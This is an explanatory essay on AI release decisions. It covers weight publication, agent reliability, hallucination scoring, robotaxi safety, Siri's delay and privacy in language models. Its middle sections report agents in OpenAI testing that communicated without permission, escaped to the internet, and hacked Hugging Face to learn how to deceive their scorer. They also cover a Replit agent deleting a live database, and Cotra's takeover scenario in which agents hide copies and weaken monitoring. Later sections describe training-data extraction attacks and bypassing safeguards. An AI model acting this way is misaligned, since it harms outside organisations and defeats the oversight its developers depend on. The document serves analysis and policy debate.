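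Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine and modify a model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, which helps them find faults and build defences. A developer can get much of this benefit with less risk by hosting the model first, correcting the faults that users find, and publishing the weights later. Hosting doesn't reveal what people will do once they remove the safeguards, so the developer would have to remove them itself and test the result before publication. Keeping weights private may not help for long, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack.

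### Harm before any release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that led that attack. In May 2026, during training, its agents began leaving one another messages in an internal software store, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. By the end of the month, some had also reached the internet without permission. In July, OpenAI gave agents a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and made contact with one another again.

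Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused because they considered it unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board as the attack spread took part. The attack did not improve the attackers' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found those answers.

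According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its three incidents. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. KTVU reports that the break-ins by Google's model dated from May, but that Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Meta's incident also happened in a test run by Irregular. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at all three companies involved one vendor,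 so a single contractor's mistake can expose several developers at once.

Testing was riskier than ordinary use in these cases because developers switch off many safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the July tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August, improved with hindsight from the attack, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Customers could not have warned either company because they were using better protected versions.

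Developers can protect their laboratories as carefully as their products without first releasing a model to learn how. Doing so might have prevented much of the damage in July, but it may not be enough as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In the meantime, the companies have many incidents to examine. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though that total does not show how many were serious.

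### Did the early failures give enough warning?

People who trust gradual progress think it can overcome most of these limits. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they argue, mild failures should appear before severe ones, and developers can correct the cause in time.

The events of 2026 partly support them. OpenAI's agents broke the rules in small ways for two months before they attacked anyone. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent only asked whether other agents had a missing file. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The attack did little lasting damage, and other companies learned from it. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its own incidents by the following day.

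But OpenAI did not act on its warnings in time. The staff on call in June decided that the test could continue. When the agents' activity crashed the software store on 4 July, the people who dealt with the crash did not know what the other team had seen in May. They repaired the store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI now admits that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. This failure of organisation doesn't refute the idea that capability grows gradually, but it means that gradual growth protects people only if developers investigate mild failures before they train or test the next model.

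Developers may have less time to correct problems. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. OpenAI needed nearly two months to understand what its agents had started doing in May. If models improve twice as fast, they will improve twice as much during the same delay before anyone corrects the problem.

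The steps may not be small, either. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that six months earlier, in a typical known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened a forbidden answer file. She feels that the July attack was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models, and might gradually gain control of the company as it handed more work to them.

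Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and each later stage of her scenario might not happen. One reader doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open to AI systems within six months. Her point about concealment is stronger. The July agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, but agents that did try might leave no clear warning. Mild failures could then become harder to see as the danger grew, even if capability rose smoothly.

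Developers can also take a warning seriously and still not learn enough from it. California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If this is accurate, the company had become much faster at detecting escapes but had not yet learned to prevent them or stop them promptly. The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. If so, other developers had no chance to learn from the rest. No court has tested these claims.

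Finding out why agents misbehave takes more access than outsiders have had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators must be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could learn more by removing parts of that data and retraining the model to see what changes. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their investigation did not cover the training in May and June. Outsiders have therefore checked much of what the agents did in July, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account of why training produced such agents.

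## How reliable must a system be before release?

Many failures of AI systems are common and visible. When an assistant books the wrong flight or misquotes a contract, somebody notices, and the developer can count how often it happens. The developer must then decide what failure rate is acceptable, and knowing what the system can do at its best does not help much. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of handling a refund correctly on each attempt. In five attempts, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one right, so it is clearly capable of the task. But its chance of handling five customers in a row correctly is only 8%.

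### How small errors add up

Reliability matters more for agents than for chatbots because one wrong step can spoil a long task. Whittaker's calculation for a 30-step task works for a task of any length: if errors are independent and stay uncorrected, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time:

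| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

The formula gives too low a success rate for agents that check their work. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Repair works well in programming, where an agent can run its code and see whether it fails. It doesn't work for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

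Errors tend to cluster, which can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on 100-step tasks. If its errors were independent, it would complete 37% of tasks without a mistake. If it instead got every step right in 98% of tasks and half the steps wrong in the other 2%, it would complete 98%. Clustering is a disadvantage when one copy of a model checks another's work. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%.

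METR's measurements of real agents show a similar drop in success rates on longer tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

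If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of every task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours. The actual gap is wider, probably because some short tasks are unexpectedly hard for the model. Many employers would want a success rate much higher than 80%. If success follows the kind of S-shaped curve METR fits to its results, the model's actual 50% and 80% horizons imply that it would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates far from two uncertain numbers, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can leave the model unsupervised with two days' work.

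### How consistent are today's agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

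Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of data, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve measures, which they grouped under four headings:

| Heading | Example of a failure | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An agent approves the same refund on three attempts out of five | Little improvement |
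| Robustness | It understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM" | Most models cope with broken tools, but rewording still trips many of them up |
| Predictability | It claims 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time | Stated confidence is more accurate, but not always higher for the tasks an agent gets right |
| Safety | It changes a booking without checking who is calling | Fewer violations, of which wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

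The team measured consistency of outcome by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds on three attempts out of five scores 0.04. The overall reliability score averages the scores for the first three headings. The team reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

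Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. They also used very different amounts of computing power on identical tasks, which makes their cost hard to predict.

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for. The study tried each benchmark with only one set of supporting software and relied on another AI model to judge safety violations. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results are best read as evidence about the trend up to mid-2026.

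### Does reliability come with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to work on reliability separately from accuracy. They accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder tasks as models improve. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time, but one may always fail on the same identifiable tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it gets wrong, but it can't do this with the second because it doesn't know which tasks those will be.

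The results partly support both sides. More capable models generally broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was more accurate. But smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more.

The consistency measure also understates progress for users. Suppose an old model fails a task five times out of five and a new one succeeds four times out of five. The consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although the new model is far more useful. The measure is designed this way to keep reliability separate from capability. But someone deciding whether to release an agent cares more about the share of tasks it gets right every time, which can rise while consistency stays flat.

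Greater capability therefore probably makes a model more reliable on tasks it has thoroughly mastered. It doesn't make the model reliable on the harder tasks it has only just become able to do, and companies advertise new models largely for those. Greater capability also hasn't consistently made agents better at recognising their own failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at reporting higher confidence on tasks they got right than on tasks they got wrong. The researchers suspect that developers have trained their models to state confidence accurately and follow rules but have worked less on consistency, though companies keep their training methods secret.

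### Why models guess

Models fail to express uncertainty partly because developers reward them for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations first to pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. A model that has rarely or never seen someone's birthday cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The researchers prove that a pretrained model produces errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays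 wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train their models to do well on these tests therefore teach them to guess when they don't know.

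The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering and penalising mistakes accordingly. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, each mistake loses nine points. The case for this scoring is mathematical, and the developers who run the main benchmarks would have to adopt it before it changed how companies train models.

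### What a model loses by declining to answer

Caution can also make a system less useful. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of another 40. If it answers them all, it gets about 69 right and 31 wrong. If it declines the 40 hard ones, it gets about 57 right and 3 wrong, avoiding 28 mistakes but withholding 12 correct answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score at a 90% threshold |
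|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −210 |
| Declines the hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 30 |

The usual scoring makes the cautious model look worse, and some users would agree that it is. A historian who will check every answer against the archives may welcome 12 more leads, but someone who will take a dose of medicine based only on the model's answer should prefer the cautious model, even if it sometimes gives no answer.

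Declining to answer helps only if the model can tell which questions are hard, because declining at random would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews research showing that larger models judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The Princeton results on GAIA suggest that models do this less well on long, open-ended tasks. The review also describes a proof that no language model can answer every possible question correctly, so developers can reduce confident errors but not eliminate them.

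The arithmetic behind the confidence threshold also gives a rough rule for when to let a system act alone. Suppose that each success is worth *b* and each failure costs *c*. On average, using the system is worthwhile if its success rate is above

*c*/(*b* + *c*)

Suppose an agent saves a company $5 of work on each invoice it handles correctly. If it only files invoices and a mistake costs $45 to fix, it needs to succeed more than 90% of the time to save money overall. If it pays them and an average mistake costs $4,995, it needs to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. But if an employee can check each result for $2 and redo the wrong ones, a success rate above 40% is enough.

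Rabanser and colleagues use this difference to explain why programming assistants became popular before they were very reliable, since a programmer reviews the code. They suggest that companies should require more reliability from agents that work without review. But the rule has a serious gap, because a company may count only its own losses. If a mistake also harms customers or strangers, *c* should include that harm, which raises the required success rate. The rule also uses averages, so it works badly for an agent whose worst mistake could ruin the company.

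### How many lives would waiting for better cars cost?

Self-driving cars allow a more careful comparison because researchers can measure the safety of both the cars and the drivers they replace. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the harm from waiting for nearly perfect cars by comparing allowing them when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

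Over 15 years, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios tested, and over 30 years it did so in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference was typically thousands of lives over 15 years but could reach hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

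Most of that benefit must come from cars becoming more than 10% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 deaths on American roads in one year. Even if self-driving cars had done all the driving, staying 10% safer would have saved only about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. The larger savings depend on early release making much safer cars available sooner. RAND assumes it would, because cars improve faster once they are on the road. If a company could learn as much from a small test fleet, waiting to sell cars to everyone would cause fewer deaths than RAND estimates.

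The comparison also assumes the public would keep accepting the cars. If they did all the driving and were 10% safer, they would still kill more than 31,000 Americans a year, and each death could lead to a lawsuit or a ban.

### What happened to Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost that acceptance after one crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most collisions, but here it made her injuries worse. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis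 in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has kept expanding. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

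The second figure is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. The first figure includes an upward adjustment to the human crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

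An independent study supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

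The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the period, and they often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo has since started driving on motorways, but paused that service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle roadworks.

According to an earlier RAND report, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven close to that distance, but people have died in crashes involving them. In September 2025, for instance, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. Waymo therefore has good evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but much weaker evidence about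 deaths.

Other drivers cause most of the serious crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When a Waymo did make a mistake, it was usually too cautious.

In one case, a Waymo that was not yet ready for motorways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. A car that stops when it is unsure is much like a model that declines to answer, but the stopped car can still endanger other drivers.

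### A good average with a persistent fault

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 American regulators began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

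Human help did not always prevent Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A company that relies on people to catch an agent's errors must therefore measure how reliable those people are.

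The buses also show that a single average isn't enough to decide whether a system is ready. Waymo could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still endanger children in one situation. Regulators could take the cars off the road, but that would bring back some of the crashes the cars avoid. They can instead require the company to fix the fault while the cars keep driving. This is probably the best policy for a fault that has not yet injured anyone, but it becomes harder to defend if repeated fixes fail.

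Cruise and Waymo are only two companies, so their histories can't prove what makes the public accept robotaxis. A Waymo car has also hit a pedestrian, a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car braked from 17 mph, the girl reported minor injuries, and Waymo kept operating while officials investigated. A developer with a good average safety record can evidently keep operating after some accidents, but it has to limit how bad they get and report them honestly.

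### Why general AI is harder to judge

Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of people driving the same streets, because the police record many of those people's crashes. Nobody has a similar human rate for mistakes in planning a trip or answering a friend's medical question. A general assistant also does thousands of different jobs. If it is better than people at 95% of them, its average may look excellent even though it gives dangerous advice on the rest.

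Even for cars, the comparison depends on which human driver is chosen. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a self-driving car can be safer than average and still be less safe than a sober, alert driver. Passengers who would otherwise drive themselves carefully might reasonably want the higher standard.

Crashes are also relatively easy to count, because American regulators require robotaxi companies to report even minor ones, along with every crash in which someone claims an injury. By contrast, a person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never discover that it was bad. Counting crashes is still laborious. The institute's researchers classified them by reading descriptions, and *Rise of the machines*, the paper on their study, warns that this will become impossible as fleets grow.

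An AI agent's mistake can do damage wherever the agent has access, while a car crash harms people close to the car. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault can cause similar damage in many places on the same day. Waymo's cars also share software, but each car can damage only what is near it.

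A developer can recreate some of the advantages of driving by releasing a system for one narrow job at a time. A clinic that uses an assistant to sort its callers can require it to do no worse than the nurses, provided the clinic also checks for rare, severe errors. That standard has no clear meaning for an assistant that can do anything its user asks.

### Apple's two-year wait for a better Siri

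Apple faced this problem with Siri, its voice assistant. In June 2024 it announced a more personal version that would search a user's emails, messages and photos, understand what was on the screen, and carry out tasks in different apps. One of Apple's example requests was "What's my passport number?" Apple planned to release these features in iOS 18, the iPhone software that came out that autumn, but held them back because the underlying design wasn't good enough, according to MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026). Apple released other AI features in the meantime.

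Apple spent part of the delay redesigning Siri rather than testing the original version, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with Google to base its next models on Gemini, as News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026) recounts. Apple seems to have gained reliability partly by switching to a more capable model, so the new Siri doesn't show that Apple could have made the old one reliable by working on it for longer.

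Apple presented the new version in June 2026 and let volunteers try it over the summer. Early testers found that Siri misunderstood some non-American accents and would not answer questions about their physical activity, even though it had access to the phone's health app. Apple released the software to everyone on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). The release came 27 months after the first announcement and two years after iOS 18.

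Customers went without the promised features for those two years, though they could use ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones for many of the same tasks. Apple now relies on a rival's models for its assistant. It also had to withdraw an advertisement for the missing features, and customers sued it for false advertising. Much of this damage came from announcing the features before they worked. If Apple had kept quiet until 2026, customers would have waited just as long, but they would not have bought phones expecting features that Apple couldn't deliver.

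Apple's delay avoided some harm, but nobody can say how much. An assistant that sends private photos to the wrong person does damage that an update cannot repair, whereas failing to find a recipe is only a nuisance. Features that act on the user's behalf therefore need a higher success rate than search features, and Apple could have held them back while releasing search first. The less risky search features might then have reached users sooner, if the same faulty design had not affected both.

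After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026) judged in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that the new Siri did all the main things he had wanted. One reviewer's satisfaction is weak evidence of reliability, because he could easily miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

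## Can privacy protection be added after release?

Developers can repair some privacy failures after release, but whether a problem can wait until then depends on where the data has gone by the time anyone notices. A company can erase a record from its own database, but removing one from a trained model is much harder. If an assistant has sent private photos to the wrong person, an update cannot bring them back, and nobody can reliably recover what strangers have copied.

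### What models memorise

Language models learn general patterns from their training data, but they also memorise some passages word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that outsiders could recover such passages with simple techniques. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones. The models produced much of the memorised text only when prompted with a particular opening, so developers can easily miss it in testing.

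Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in fees (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They checked the model's output for word-for-word matches with nine terabytes of text from the web. In their tests on other models, they required a match of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), because shorter ones could be coincidences. They estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much.

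Earlier tests had made ChatGPT look about 50 times more private than any previous model. The researchers suspected this was because OpenAI had trained it to act as a helpful assistant, which rarely recites web pages. That training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Under the new attack, ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often as it normally did. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. A company can use such notice to block the reported attack, but the memorised text stays in the weights, and someone else may find another way to extract it.

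Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 70.3% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers tried 11 copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book.

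A famous novel appears on the web many times, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a letter that appeared there only once. Developers have also since replaced all four models. But the study shows that, two years after the ChatGPT attack, safeguards added after pretraining still hid memorised text unevenly.

### Why a model cannot simply forget

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. A company can erase data from a database by deleting a row, but training a model spreads the influence of each passage across billions of numbers that also hold everything else the model has learned. The sure way to remove a passage is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which can take months for a frontier model.

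Researchers are looking for a faster method, called machine unlearning, that adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a statistical test that Google developed to check whether the adjustment worked. *Machine unlearning* (Nachez) reports that Google had not yet validated the test on large language models. Other tests also have weaknesses, and *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) calls reliable evaluation an open research question.

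A developer that promises to remove people's data from a model later is therefore relying on a method that nobody can yet check properly. The model may stop giving out an address when asked directly but still reveal it in response to an unusual request, much as ChatGPT did with its training data. If the developer has published the weights, even perfect unlearning would leave the data in the copies other people have downloaded.

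### Differential privacy

Developers can instead train a model so that no single record has much effect on it. The standard way to guarantee this is differential privacy. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that one includes a certain record and the other leaves it out. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. The method is differentially private if every result is nearly as likely with the record as without it. For any set *S* of possible results,

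P(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two runs swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. If δ is ignored, studying the model can multiply an outsider's estimate of the odds that a passage was in its training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An outsider who thought there was a 1% chance could become at most 7% sure. One who started at 50% could reach 88%, so even this guarantee is far from perfect secrecy. At an ε of 8 the odds can grow by a factor of about 3,000, and at 16 by a factor of nearly 9 million. Real leaks are usually much smaller than these limits, but an ε of 8 or 16 doesn't guarantee that they will be.

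Google trained VaultGemma on batches of about 518,000 passages. It limited how much any one passage could change the model's weights, then added random noise to the combined change. The noise helps hide the effect of one passage but is small compared with the effect of a pattern that thousands of passages share. The model can therefore learn how people usually write a formal letter without learning the phone number in one letter.

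Google tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or approximately. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced training text at a measurable rate.

But the guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage, not to each person, so the model can learn a rumour about someone if dozens of web pages repeat it. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) agree that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where a developer knows which data belongs to whom.

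### The price in capability

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models of its size from roughly five years earlier, by Google's own estimate. The technical report compares it with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the older GPT-2:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
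| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |

Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy accounts for only part of the gap. The model lost most on trivia, which is unsurprising because an obscure fact may appear in only a few passages, and the training method cannot distinguish an obscure fact about a river from a private fact about a person.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models tend to make something up when they have not learned a fact, rather than say they don't know it. The researchers had models write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics and counted how many of the claims were correct. VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before any of the articles existed. The researchers suspect that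 the noise added in private training makes a model spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

They also trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With privacy protection at an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. The researchers did not try training private models to answer "I don't know". Doing so might reduce the false statements, but it would not supply the missing facts.

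Developers can reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by adding it only during fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for such training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters (adjustable numbers) this way, compared with VaultGemma's one billion. The method suits a hospital that wants to adapt an existing model to its patients' notes. It protects the notes but does not erase anything the model memorised in pretraining, and VaultGemma's makers warn that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security.

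Accuracy can fall sharply here too. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. With differential privacy, its accuracy on AG, a test of sorting news stories by topic, fell from 90% to 77% at an ε of 8 and 75% at an ε of 3. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 80% to 48% and 46%, when guessing would score about 33%. Nearly all the loss came from using differential privacy at all, since the weaker guarantee, an ε of 8, recovered only about two percentage points on each test.

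Both of these 2026 studies still use VaultGemma as their example of a privately pretrained model. If regulators required every model to have a privacy guarantee like VaultGemma's from the start, developers would have to give up frontier capability for years. For text that is already public, the guarantee is probably not worth that loss. Developers can remove sensitive records before training and use methods that reduce memorisation without guaranteeing to prevent it. Successive ordinary Gemma models have memorised less and less this way. For medical records or private messages, the loss of capability is a reason to leave the data out of general models altogether.

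### Conversations, memories and mailboxes

People tell chatbots many private things that were never on the web, and a chatbot's memory feature may store them for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had saved about a group of participants. It found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it and 52% contained psychological information, such as what a person wanted or believed. Researchers trained other models to rephrase people's questions before sending them, and more than 94% of the rephrased questions could no longer be tied to the sensitive information.

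Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, object that when someone mentions a health problem in one conversation, ChatGPT can carry it into later ones without asking at the time. A developer can correct this after release by making the system ask before it saves anything and by letting users delete what it has already stored. These remedies work only if the data has not left the company. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI could fix the bug but could not take back what those users had seen.

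Agents expose data that nobody chose to type into a chatbot, which is why Signal wants them kept out of private messages. An agent with access to a mailbox can read emails from people who have never used the product and cannot change its settings. One that watches the screen can see whatever the user opens. A user can change a leaked password but not a leaked diagnosis. A developer that isn't sure an agent is secure can still release one that searches a person's files, provided that it cannot send anything outside without approval. If the developer adds that restriction after a leak, it protects only the data that has not leaked yet.

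### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Ten days after the March 2023 leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, leaving Italians without it at a time when it had few close rivals. ThePrint reports that by the time OpenAI restored access, it had addressed several of the Garante's concerns, including people's right to refuse the use of their personal data for training.

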